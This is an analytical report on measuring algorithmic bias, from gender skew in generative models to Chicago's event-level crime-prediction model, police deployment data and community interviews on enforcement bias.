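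These results do not look like simple magnification of a real pattern. A model that exaggerated existing differences would show too many women in mostly female jobs, but one version showed women in only 17% of its pictures of teachers, who are 74% female according to the statistics. In language models, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) did find the pattern expected from magnification. Across 41 occupations, the models produced too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones.

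Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked an open language model, OLMo 3, to write stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Women made up a larger share of the characters than of the actual workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. This skew grew with each stage of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the original model. If the original model wrote about a woman 40% of the time for a given job, the final model would do so about 68% of the time.

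The examples used in the first of these stages do not explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The experiment covers one fairly small model, but it suggests that training choices can create a skew that is hard to find in either the workforce or the fine-tuning data.

Models depart from similar labour statistics in different directions, so they cannot all be mirroring the same workforce. But this comparison does not show that any model amplified a bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that a model whose output differs from real-world statistics may be repeating its training data, which could already be more skewed than the world is.

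### Amplification that comes from the measurement

Even comparing a model's output with its training data can give a misleading measure of bias. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares images from early versions of Stable Diffusion with the captioned pictures used to train it. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones, which looks like amplification. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison was with training pictures whose captions did not mention it either. Among those, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated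 pictures.

Across 62 occupations, the average amplification was 12.57 percentage points at first. It fell to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues removed captions that stated a gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. About two-thirds of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between the captions and the prompts. This is very useful for understanding how the model learns, but it is less reassuring for users, because someone who types "engineer" still gets pictures in which nine out of ten engineers are men.

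Later work found other ways the method can affect the result. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image models without captions or prompts, which removes the problem of mismatched wording. They used the same classifier to label the original and generated pictures. The average difference between the two sets was less than one percentage point for clear-cut features and at least three points for features that come in degrees. For features of the second kind, the classifier has to set a cutoff, and if many pictures lie near it, a slight shift in the images moves many of them across. Most of the features were not social categories, so the small differences are not a reason for reassurance about race or gender in commercial systems.

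The settings used to generate an image also affect bias. Roos and colleagues kept a trained version of Stable Diffusion fixed and varied the number of steps it took to generate a picture of a lawyer. The share of male lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. In models trained on datasets with a known skew, some settings produced less bias than the training data and others produced more, so it is hard to attribute a single amount of bias to the model itself.

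### When models learn from their own output

Feedback and amplification can also combine, because text written by models increasingly ends up in the data for later models. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly retrained a small language model on professional biographies it had written itself. They measured how much better it recognised one gender's occupations than the other's. When each biography began with the opening words of a human one, this gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The gap score had already reached 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test had hardly changed, so bias could grow before anyone noticed a loss of quality.

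With a different way of generating the biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. By then, the model's general-knowledge score had fallen from 42% to about 25%, roughly what guessing would score on four-option questions. Some of the narrowing may have happened just because the model had become bad at the task for everyone.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found no general tendency for bias to grow. They had a small model write new prompts from its own earlier ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They measured bias by how closely the prompts resembled stereotypically male or female ones. A low starting bias rose from 8.0% to 10.9%, and a high one fell from 27.3% to 20.3%. They infer that bias moves towards a level inherent to the model, around 11%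 to 13%. Three rounds provide little evidence for this, especially since the high-bias case ended well above that level. The results also differed on a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs. It rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the low-bias case and hardly changed in the high-bias one.

### What the number establishes

In the first world, North and South have the same amount of crime. If a tool there flags people in the South three times as often, the bias of 3 to 1 is the product of three ratios: 1 for offences, 2 for the chance that an offence leads to arrest, and 1.5 for exaggeration by the model. A fair comparison of the flags with the arrest records would reveal the 1.5. Only evidence from outside the police could show that the remaining factor of 2 came from policing. If officers had already been following the tool's advice, the tool might also have caused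 some of that factor.

The 3 to 1 figure by itself shows how much more the tool flags one district than the other. This may be enough to justify an inquiry, or a demand that the police explain why they use the tool. It does not show that people in the South commit more crime, or that the police treat them unfairly. The mirror argument is right that such a gap usually has a history outside the software, but the gap alone does not show what that history is.

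Separating the ratios would also leave a moral question open. In the second world, a good survey would show that the South really has twice as much crime, but not why. The city would still have to decide whether to send it more patrols or something else. Eidelson argues that even perfectly accurate predictions can be objectionable if acting on them deepens an existing pattern of disadvantage.

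## Why use measured bias as evidence instead of only correcting it?

Tracing a gap like the 3 to 1 in the last example to its causes takes much more work than adjusting the software that produced it. Anyone who wants to use measured bias as evidence has to show that this work is worth doing. The case for it seems to rest on four premises:

1. The disparity is real, and doesn't come from the way somebody measured it.
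2. Somebody can identify its source, at least well enough to choose between responses.
3. The measurement tells an institution something that it has to answer.
4. The affected communities can use it.

The mirror argument concerns only the first two. A gap could satisfy both and still change nothing, because nobody with power has to respond to it.

### Four roles for computing

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) responds to critics who say that fairness research takes existing institutions for granted. For example, a university could equalise its admission offers across groups without changing the bad high schools. Abebe and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think computing research can still support larger reforms in four roles.

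Measuring an algorithm's bias can help diagnose a problem without solving it. Latanya Sweeney found that an advertising system was more likely to show arrest-related ads to people who searched for first names common among African Americans. This probably reflected which ads users clicked on, in which case the finding is evidence about the public as well as the software.

Computing acts as a formalizer when it forces an institution to specify what it wants. A judge at a bail hearing is supposed to consider whether the defendant will flee or seriously hurt somebody. Some risk tools instead predict any missed court date, including dates people miss because they have no transport. Once that choice is written into a model, advocates can object to it.

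Computing serves as a rebuttal when it shows that no technical fix can do what its supporters hope. The arithmetic behind the 20% and 5% false alarm rates shows this, because it applies to human judges as well as software.

The last role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about poverty, but it probably attracted more attention because it approached poverty through algorithms.

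Each role can backfire. Critics who show that a surveillance tool is inaccurate may get a more accurate one, and people angry at an algorithm may forget the policy behind it. Abebe and colleagues also warn against confusing diagnosis with treatment. The extent of homelessness and mass incarceration is well known, but there still isn't enough political will to address them. Better measurement does not solve this lack of will, which is a serious problem for the third premise.

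### Measuring the right gap

The size of a disparity depends on what an analyst adjusts for. In 1955 Duke Power, an American electricity company, began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which made most Black employees ineligible. A study that compared Black and white workers with the same education could have found hardly any disparity, because adjusting for education would have hidden the rule's effect. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Its decision established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

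Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose adjusting only for what could justify a decision. They studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. Jung and colleagues trained a model on the first two years of stops to estimate, from what the officer had recorded, the chance that a person was armed. They then applied the model to the 1.2 million later stops and compared how often police frisked people of different races who had the same estimated risk.

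| Adjustment | How much more often police frisked Black and Hispanic people than white people |
|---|---|
| None | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| Everything the officer recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The second method gives a small gap because it treats every recorded reason as a good one. Officers' notes of "furtive movements", for instance, were correlated with race but poorly predicted who had a weapon. The third gap is larger than the unadjusted one because the white people police stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

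The risk estimates are imperfect because police learned whether people were armed only by frisking them, and officers may have noticed things they did not write down. But Jung and colleagues calculate that a large gap would remain even if their estimates were wrong, on average, by half of the 1.7% rate at which frisks found weapons. The method also examines only people police had stopped, so it would miss any bias in whom they chose to stop.

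### Tracing the gap to a source

Mayson proposes running risk algorithms "in reverse" to find the sources of racial disparities. An auditor would first check whether the tool predicts equally well for each group. If it doesn't, the data on one group may be poor, or the same input may mean different things for different groups, as a past arrest did in New Orleans. Some developers of risk tools have found the same pattern, and Mayson thinks such findings would support changes to policing.

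If the tool predicts equally well for everyone, the gap comes from a difference in how often the predicted event is recorded. The auditor then has to work out how much of that difference is real and how much comes from distorted records. The algorithm is less useful for this step because arrest records alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) develop a similar method for decisions such as hiring. They trace a disparity to three choices people make when building a model: the outcome it predicts, the inputs it can use, and the training procedure, including the choice of past cases. They attribute any remaining disparity to disadvantages outside the decision.

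Suppose a data-entry firm's model shortlists 60% of men and 40% of women. It predicts how many hours people will work, which disadvantages people with more duties at home. An auditor retrains it to predict the amount of data entered, and the gap falls from 20 points to 8. Choosing to predict hours therefore accounted for 12 points of the gap. Nobody can run this test on a human manager, and managers often don't know why they chose one applicant over another.

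The remaining 8 points are harder to interpret. Women may enter less data at this firm because their colleagues are hostile to them, and a model trained to predict performance can't show how they would do in a better workplace. The records may also understate what women applicants can do, for example if a manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interview badly. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss both problems. Some of what looks like disadvantage originating outside the firm could therefore be the firm's own doing.

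### Answering risk with support

If an audit finds that one group commits more of a certain crime, Mayson's case for responding with support depends on separating risk from blame. A court can punish people for what they have done, but a risk score only estimates what will happen if nothing changes, and it may be high because of poverty. The sensible response to risk alone is whatever prevents the most harm with the least burden. There is little evidence that electronic monitoring does this better than help with housing, work or treatment, and monitoring adds to the disadvantages that raised the risk.

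This would also change the consequences of a false alarm. The hypothetical tool from the start of this report wrongly flagged 10 people in group A. That is a serious injustice if a flag leads to jail, but if it leads to an offer of job training, they only get an offer they may not have needed.

Mayson's main example is a court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent crime. Judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps them find housing and work or recover a suspended driving licence. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were arrested again or lost their parole, against 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. This is encouraging, but people who enrol may differ from those who don't in ways the comparison doesn't account for. Mayson, who discloses that she volunteered there, also describes a less successful model in which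 police promise high-risk people more support and threaten them with harsher punishment, but the support tends to disappear. If her own proposal fails, this seems the most likely reason, since most of the agencies that hold the scores have no training in social work.

She allows exceptions for people who pose an acute threat, and her proposal leaves punishment for past crimes in place.

### Who has to answer?

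An institution may ignore an unwelcome number unless a law or public pressure forces it to respond. The legal argument for using measured bias as evidence relies mainly on disparate impact. In an employment case, a worker must identify a particular practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the job requires it. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

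In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the American legal scholars Kim and Eisler argue that this doctrine suits algorithms better than people. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a nationwide case against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers had made separate decisions and the workers could not show a common practice behind them. But in 2025 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a collective case against the hiring-software company Workday, describing its AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Lawyers can also test an alternative model and measure how much it would reduce the disparity.

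However, few such cases have succeeded. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own rejection. Kim and Eisler want courts to let testers sue after sending in fictitious applications, as they already can in housing cases. They also want employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group, and regulators to have a right to aggregate results.

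Kleinberg and colleagues would require organisations to store a model's training data and other components, and to let outsiders examine and experiment with them. Search engines and advertising systems change so fast that their owners may keep no version to examine, and vendors that sell software to governments often want to keep its workings secret. They think discrimination could become even harder to detect without such safeguards. In their follow-up article, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), they likewise promise easier detection only with "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems".

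Those changes have been slow, and some have gone the other way. In a June 2026 memo, the Trump administration indicated it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims, which it considers constitutionally doubtful. A later administration could reverse this, and Illinois has its own law against AI with discriminatory effects in employment. A successful claim might also lead to a race-conscious remedy, which the Supreme Court increasingly rejects. Researchers also don't always produce the numbers a court needs. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), a large gap remains between academic work on fairness and the tools that regulators and plaintiffs require.

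Companies sometimes respond to evidence of bias without a lawsuit. After researchers showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed worse on women and people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM reported improvements. But these were their own products, which they could fix themselves. When a disparity comes from housing, schools and policing together, it is harder to find someone who has to answer for it.

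### Evidence for communities and policymakers

In *Rethinking algorithmic bias*, Ziosi focuses more on policy than on lawsuits. Her example is a credit-scoring model that overestimates how often borrowers from marginalised communities will default. She would compare its predictions with the history of redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, and ask the people affected about their experience. The results could support stronger action against discrimination or wider access to financial services.

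This example needs more care than Ziosi gives it, because a match between high risk scores and old redlining maps fits two explanations. The model may predict more defaults than actually happen, an error the lender can correct. Or people in those neighbourhoods may really default more often because redlining left their families with less wealth. In that case, the predictions could be accurate, and the case for changing policy would be stronger.

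Her approach resembles older work on the politics of statistics. In *Statactivism* (2014), Bruno, Didier and Vitale describe how activists use statistics for criticism, including by turning an institution's own numbers against it. An agency will find it hard to dismiss figures it collected itself. But activists who use those figures also inherit the agency's categories, and the figures will not show a disparity the agency never recorded.

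Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi (2023) apply a similar idea to medicine in *Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care*. They would study skewed data as artifacts that can reveal the values and practices of the institutions that made them, rather than treat the data as garbage to clean up, as computer scientists often do. If a hospital's records contain fewer test results for one group of patients, for example, a developer might fill in the missing values, but it would also be worth asking whether doctors order fewer tests for those patients.

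In all these versions, affected communities need access to the data and someone who can analyse it. They also need a reason to make the effort, since people who live with a disparity may feel they already know about it.

### When is correcting the model enough?

Sometimes correcting the bias removes the harm. If a face-recognition system fails on darker-skinned women because its training data included too few pictures of them, adding more may solve the problem.

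Kleinberg and colleagues found a less obvious case when they simulated college admissions with data on American students. High school results predicted college performance differently for Black and white students. A model that ignored race made the same prediction for everyone with the same results, so it ranked some very promising Black applicants near the bottom. They compared it with a model that could use race, at the same academic standard, with 14% of admitted students predicted to get low grades. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by the first model and 19% of those admitted by the second. The second model was fairer to promising Black applicants because it was more accurate, although American law might not allow a college to use it.

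The situation is different when the model accurately reproduces a difference in the records. The invented tool flagged 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, the same numbers that police re-arrested. If the developer adjusted it to flag 35 in each group, it would miss at least 15 people in group A whom police would re-arrest, and flag at least 15 in group B whom they would not.

If a flag means jail, the correction spares 15 people in group A from jail. But the police still re-arrest 50 people in one group and 20 in the other, and anyone who checks only the flags will no longer see a reason to ask why. If a flag means support, the same correction takes 15 places away from group A.

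Abebe and colleagues point out that fixing hiring decisions can distract from a workplace that drives women out. They also describe how a measurement loses its value as evidence once people aim for it. US regulators treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's as strong evidence of disparate impact. If an employer selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 75%. Raising the women's rate to 48% brings the ratio to 80%, and the employer may then stop looking for the reason for the gap, even if that reason hasn't changed.

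An institution could use a corrected model for decisions and keep publishing the uncorrected model's results. Similarly, Mayson wants tools that estimate risk to describe existing patterns as faithfully as possible, because a distorted estimate would be useless for diagnosis, but accepts that tools for allocating loans or housing may need different standards.

### Measuring a tool without using it

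If bias is useful evidence, a police department might claim that it should keep a harmful tool to continue collecting that evidence. Some arguments for algorithmic evidence come close to this. Kim and Eisler see replacing human gatekeepers with algorithms as an opportunity, because an algorithm's disparities are easier to test. But applicants would face the algorithm's mistakes immediately, while most of the reporting and audit rules they want do not exist yet. An algorithm used across a court system can also do far more damage than one bad judge.

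Measuring bias often requires only old records and a copy of the model. Jung and colleagues built their model to predict whether a stopped person had a weapon years after the police stops, and no officer used it to decide whom to frisk. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's records without sending anyone on patrol. An employer could score last year's applicants without showing the scores to any manager. The same methods can reveal bias in human decisions, so an institution can collect this evidence without automating any decisions.

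Using measured bias as evidence requires keeping the records. When the AMS deleted its banned algorithm, it protected job seekers' data but presumably also prevented anyone from auditing the full set of 96 models later. A regulator that wants both privacy and evidence could ban a tool but let a restricted archive keep a copy.

Some biases appear only in use. Mayson cites two studies which argue that racial disparities in outcomes came more from how people responded to risk scores than from the scores themselves. Testing the model alone would have missed this. An advertising system can learn bias from its users' clicks only once it is running, and a feedback loop in policing requires real patrols. Outsiders without a copy of a company's model also have to test the live product, for example with invented applicants.

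These are good reasons to monitor systems that are already running, but they don't do much to justify introducing a new one. One of the two studies Mayson cites was an experiment with volunteers or paid subjects, so researchers can investigate at least some of these effects before a court adopts a tool. If the other effects would only show up in a real trial, the people the tool scores bear the risk, and it would be much safer to use the tool first to decide who is offered help than to decide who goes to jail.

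## How was bias in police enforcement measured in Chicago?

Ziosi and Pruss asked people about an algorithm that its developers had used to measure bias by running it on old records. No police department had deployed it when the interviews were published in May 2024. Rotaru, Huang and colleagues (2021), at the University of Chicago, described the model in a preprint, *Precise Event-level Prediction of Urban Crime Reveals Signature of Enforcement Bias*, which developed work that some of them had posted in 2019. The final version, *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, followed in 2022. The team wanted to predict crime and to use the predictions to look for enforcement bias, meaning uneven patrolling, arrests or other police action across neighbourhoods.

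Chicago's police had already tried prediction with the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on factors such as their arrest histories. They began using it in 2012 and dropped it in 2019 after investigators found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. In *Watching the Watchers*, a blog post about the new model, the model's senior author blames much of that failure on hand-picked factors. The new model uses only the dates, places and types of past incidents and arrests, though the team still had to choose which types of incident to include.

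### Predicting crime from the city's log

Chicago publishes a log of reported incidents, with the time, place and type of each and the number of arrests. The team used violent crimes (homicide, assault and battery) and property crimes (burglary, theft and car theft). They left out drug crimes, partly because police may record them in a biased way. They divided the city into squares about 1,000 feet across and dropped those where fewer than 5% of days had any incident. For each of the remaining 2,205 squares, they recorded whether each day had any violent crimes, any property crimes and any arrests, but not how many.

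This gives 2,205 × 3, or 6,615, daily sequences of yes and no. The team then tested whether each sequence helps to predict each of the others, and itself, at every delay from 0 to 60 days. That makes 6,615 × 6,615 × 61, or about 2.67 billion, possible links. For each link, an algorithm sorts the histories of the source sequence into groups, so that all the histories in a group are followed by roughly the same chance of an event at the target. The strength of the link is

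γ = 1 − (uncertainty about the target, knowing the source) / (uncertainty about the target, not knowing it).

The team kept the roughly 62 million links with a γ of at least 0.01, meaning that the source removes at least 1% of the uncertainty. A regression then combines all the links to a target into one risk score. They call the result a Granger network, after the economist Clive Granger, who proposed treating one series as a cause of another if the first improves predictions of the second. This is a weak sense of "cause". For example, burglaries in one square might predict thefts in another because the same events draw crowds to both. In the final version of the paper, the team accepts that the data cannot establish causation.

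Rotaru and colleagues trained the network on three years of records and tested it on the following year, predicting a week ahead. On average, it had about a 90% chance of giving a higher score to a random day with a crime than to a random day without one, compared with 50% for guessing. A prediction counted as correct if the crime happened within a day of the predicted date. Most squares have no crime on most days, so even a network this good produces many false alarms. At best, 46% of its predictions of violent crime in Chicago and 43% of its predictions of property crime were correct.

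### Simulating a rise in crime

To study the police, the team asked what the network would predict if crime went up. Li, Huang and colleagues (2019), an earlier version of the same team, explained the procedure in *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism*:

1. Take the log and turn randomly chosen days without a violent crime into days with one, until the rate has risen by a set amount, up to 10%.
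2. Feed the altered log to the network and predict how often arrests will happen in each square a week later.
3. Compare this with the prediction from the unaltered log.
4. Repeat the exercise for property crime, and compare the changes in arrests with a map of economic hardship.

Nobody observed this rise in crime, and nobody observed the change in arrests. Both exist only in the model. With a 10% rise, Rotaru and colleagues got these results:

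| Simulated rise | Average change where arrests rose | Average change where arrests fell |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | +15.3% | −36.3% |
| Property crime | +17.9% | −36.4% |

The columns group places by how arrests changed, and the map shows that arrests rose mostly in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell mostly in poorer ones. On average across the city, arrests fell by about 30%. The pattern was similar in each year from 2014 to 2017. The team also ran a regression, in which greater hardship was associated with a fall in arrests. But the regression included both a hardship index and measures that overlap heavily with it, such as poverty, unemployment and income, so the index's separate effect is hard to interpret.

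The study found a weaker police response in poor areas, but those areas could still have too much policing, as many readers would expect. The finding concerns how policing changes when violent crime rises, not the usual amount of policing. Suppose police normally make 40 arrests a month in a poor district and 10 in a rich one. If violent crime rises and arrests change by the averages in the table, police will make about 25 arrests in the poor district and between 11 and 12 in the rich one. That is still more than twice as many in the poor district. Its residents could reasonably complain both that police arrest too many people there and that they fail to respond when crime gets worse.

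A separate study, *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, sets out a way to count two kinds of prediction error for each ethnic group in Chicago. It treats predictions that are too high as potential over-policing and predictions that are too low as potential under-policing.

### Did police leave the poorer areas?

Rotaru and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortage of police. They argue that when crime rises, a city with too few officers prioritises its wealthier neighbourhoods and draws officers away from the others. But they had no data on where the officers were, so they inferred this movement from arrests.

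Some of the predicted fall in arrests in disadvantaged neighbourhoods could have a simpler explanation than police responding less to crime. The model may also be predicting less crime there, because adding crimes often lowers the crime it predicts for later. For instance, more property crime leads to predictions of less violent crime, and this effect is concentrated in disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

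A fall in recorded crime could mean that police have left, because fewer officers record fewer crimes. The team interprets its results from six other American cities this way. It had no arrest data for those cities, and found that a simulated rise in crime led to fewer recorded crimes later, especially in poorer areas. But applying this explanation to Chicago would make the evidence circular, because the log alone cannot show that police withdrew if both a drop in crime and a drop in recording count as signs of withdrawal.

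In 2019, the team interpreted the same kind of result differently. Li and colleagues took the link between more property crime and less violent crime as support for "broken windows" policing, the theory that cracking down on minor offences prevents serious ones. They reasoned that stricter enforcement would add property crimes to the log, much as the simulation did. The same set of simulations therefore gave grounds both for more aggressive policing and for accusing the police of bias. In the final version of the paper, the team says that neighbourhood wealth confounds these effects and that they need more work. The team also became more cautious about the claim of bias. In 2019, they called the analysis "direct validation" of the idea that cities favour their wealthier areas, whereas in the 2022 abstract they say only that the simulations "suggest" a biased response.

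The size of the effect is another reason for caution. It is hard to see why 10% more crime would leave police so short of time that arrests fell by 30% on average. If officers had only moved to richer areas, one would expect more of the lost arrests to reappear there, although an average of percentage changes does not give the total number of arrests. The network also learned from real crimes, which cluster in time and place, so its predictions may be unreliable when extra crimes are scattered through the log at random. A network of correlations can predict next week's log very well without being able to show what happens if crime or enforcement increases. In a University of Chicago press release, however, the senior author, Ishanu Chattopadhyay, called the model a "digital twin" that can show this.

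### Checks without the model

The final version adds two checks that use the raw log. Both are useful because they involve real changes in crime.

The first relies on the seasons. Between February and the summer months of 2014 to 2017, crime rose by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor neighbourhoods. Compared with the city-wide average, the number of arrests per crime went up in rich neighbourhoods and down in poor ones. This is better evidence than the simulation, since it cannot be an artefact of the network, and it compares arrests with crimes instead of looking at arrests alone. It still leaves several explanations besides police priorities:

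- **Type of offence.** "Property crime" covers both burglary and shoplifting. If summer brings more shoplifting to wealthy shopping districts, where guards often hold the suspect until police arrive, arrests per crime will rise there without any change in what the police do.
- **Reporting.** Residents who distrust the police report fewer crimes, and the crimes they do report may be harder or easier to solve than the rest. The team tried to limit this problem by choosing offences that people are less likely to leave unreported, but many people don't report a minor theft or a fight.
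- **Witnesses.** Police often need a witness to make an arrest for assault. If people in poorer areas are less willing to talk to officers, the same effort will produce fewer arrests. Past police behaviour may be the reason for their reluctance, but sending more patrols would not necessarily overcome it.

Researchers could examine the first by comparing arrests for one narrow offence at a time, which the public log should allow. The second requires another source, such as emergency calls. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) combines 911 calls with police stops in New York and New Orleans to look for bias in enforcement, reporting or both.

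The second check tests whether arrests move between neighbouring communities from one day to the next. For each of Chicago's 77 community areas, the team correlated the daily change in arrests with the next day's change in each poorer neighbouring area, and kept the most negative correlation. Wealthier communities had more negative values, which would fit police moving in from poorer areas nearby. But a wealthy community usually has more neighbours poorer than itself, and the lowest of five correlations tends to be lower than the lowest of two, even if all are random. The team could have avoided this by using the average correlation.

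The Chicago evidence, mainly the seasonal check, makes a weaker police response in poor areas plausible. It does not establish that police moved to wealthier areas, or how large the difference in response is. The 36% figure describes a model's behaviour, so quoting it as a measurement of what Chicago's police did would be a mistake.

### What the team recommended

The team suggested allocating police more equitably, according to need, and using their tools to track whether a city was moving toward that goal. They also warned that the crime log almost certainly contains bias from unequal reporting and surveillance, and doubted that any statistical method could reliably remove it. The same bias affects other crime-prediction tools.

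The team was especially worried that people would conclude that poor neighbourhoods need tougher policing, which could lead to more police abuse where residents already feel over-policed. This concern is hard to reconcile with their recommendation. If a city measures need by reported crime, allocating patrols by need will send more of them to poorer neighbourhoods, which is close to the policy the team feared. They may have meant a different kind of policing, such as helping victims faster without making more stops, but a city can't learn how to provide that from a model that predicts only crimes and arrests.

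Others had similar concerns about misuse. In the commentary *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, Papachristos (2022) accepted that the tool predicts crime more accurately but warned that researchers must take care that their findings do not do more harm than good. According to the Los Angeles Times, civil liberties advocates argue that policing technology built on biased data has contributed to more patrols in Black and Latino neighbourhoods and to false accusations.

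### Counting police without police records

The Chicago data lack a record of where the police were. American police departments rarely publish this, so Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, estimated it for New York using dashcam images from ride-share drivers' cars. They trained an image-recognition model on 9,449 labelled pictures and ran it on 24.8 million street images from 2020. The model detected police vehicles in 233,596 of them.

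They checked that the model was about equally reliable in neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial makeup, then corrected the counts for its mistakes. Next, they calculated how likely a member of each group was to see a police vehicle near home, weighting each small census area by the number of group members who lived there. They used only images from October 2020 onwards for this step, because the earlier ones covered the city very unevenly.

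| Residents of residential zones | Police vehicles, relative to the city average |
|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic | 1.08 |
| White | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.81 |
| Poorest quarter of areas | 1.19 |
| Richest quarter of areas | 0.91 |

When Franchi and colleagues included commercial zones, the richest areas went from having the fewest police vehicles to having the most. Commercial zones had nearly twice the city average. The same images could therefore support either the claim that police favour the rich or the claim that they crowd the poor, depending on which streets an analyst counted.

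The method misses unmarked cars and officers on foot, drivers may avoid places with many police, such as protests, and the images come from a few weeks of the pandemic. It measures where police vehicles are, not what officers do when crime rises. Heavier policing in New York's poor residential areas is consistent with the Chicago finding but doesn't confirm it.

*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 likely officers in 21 large cities, including Chicago, between February and November 2017. It classed a phone as an officer's if it regularly visited a police station and travelled around the city between visits. Police spent more time in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and differences in homicides, income and other neighbourhood characteristics explained only about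 a third of this disparity. Among otherwise similar neighbourhoods, those with a median income $10,000 lower had about 4% more police time.

In the six cities with suitable arrest records, including Chicago, a neighbourhood whose Black share was 10 percentage points higher had about 21% more arrests, and almost 13% more per hour of police presence. These are averages over ten months and several cities, so they do not show what happened in Chicago when crime rose. But the phone data cover most of 2017, one of the years that Rotaru and colleagues analysed. Someone with access to both datasets could check whether officers spent less time in Chicago's poorer neighbourhoods as crime rose that summer. If they did, the team's explanation would be much stronger. If officers stayed and arrests per crime still fell, the cause would have to be something else, such as the mix of offences or witnesses'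 willingness to help.

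## What did people in Chicago take the measured bias to show?

The Chicago model's developers inferred enforcement bias from a simulation in which arrests fell in poor neighbourhoods as crime rose. Ziosi and Pruss wanted to know what people around the city would do with such evidence. They approached 62 people and interviewed 18. Seven worked for community organisations, including four at associations that help people returning from prison. Six were researchers, one of whom had helped develop the model. The other five were public-sector workers, including two police officers and a county commissioner.

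Only eight of the 18 interviewees had direct experience with or knowledge of the algorithm. Several others had never come across it and talked about policing in Chicago more broadly. Ziosi, who did all the interviews, asked people what enforcement bias meant to them, why it exists and what an ideal solution would look like. The published interview guide has no step for showing them the model's results.

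Many interviewees seem to have had a different gap in mind from the one the developers described. The developers complained that the police response was too weak in poor neighbourhoods, whereas interviewees from community organisations and the public sector tended to call such neighbourhoods "overpoliced". Ziosi and Pruss notice the difference but still treat the answers as uses of the model's bias. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people interpret enforcement bias in general than of how they would respond to this result.

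### What Chicago had already tried

People in Chicago had reasons to be suspicious of police technology. The Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", was designed to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the list and its successor. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the score took account of how often someone had been shot, battered or assaulted. Being attacked could therefore bring a person to the attention of the police. Early versions also used gang affiliation and drug arrests.

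The Inspector General criticised poor training for officers and weak controls on access to the system. The programme may also have penalised people for arrests that never led to a conviction, according to a summary in Community Resource Hub's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said the databases covered more than 300,000 people, disproportionately people of colour.

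ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to suspected gunfire, detects events rather than predicting them. Chicago installed it only on the South and West Sides, where most residents are Black or Latino. Opposition grew after police killed a 13-year-old boy, Adam Toledo, in March 2021 in an incident that involved ShotSpotter. The Inspector General's report *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology* matched 2.1% of police responses to alerts with at least one recorded stop. A keyword search found another 1,366 stops that might have been connected to the system. With about 50,000 alerts in the analysis, 2.1% is only around 1,050 responses, so the 2.1% figure could be far too low.

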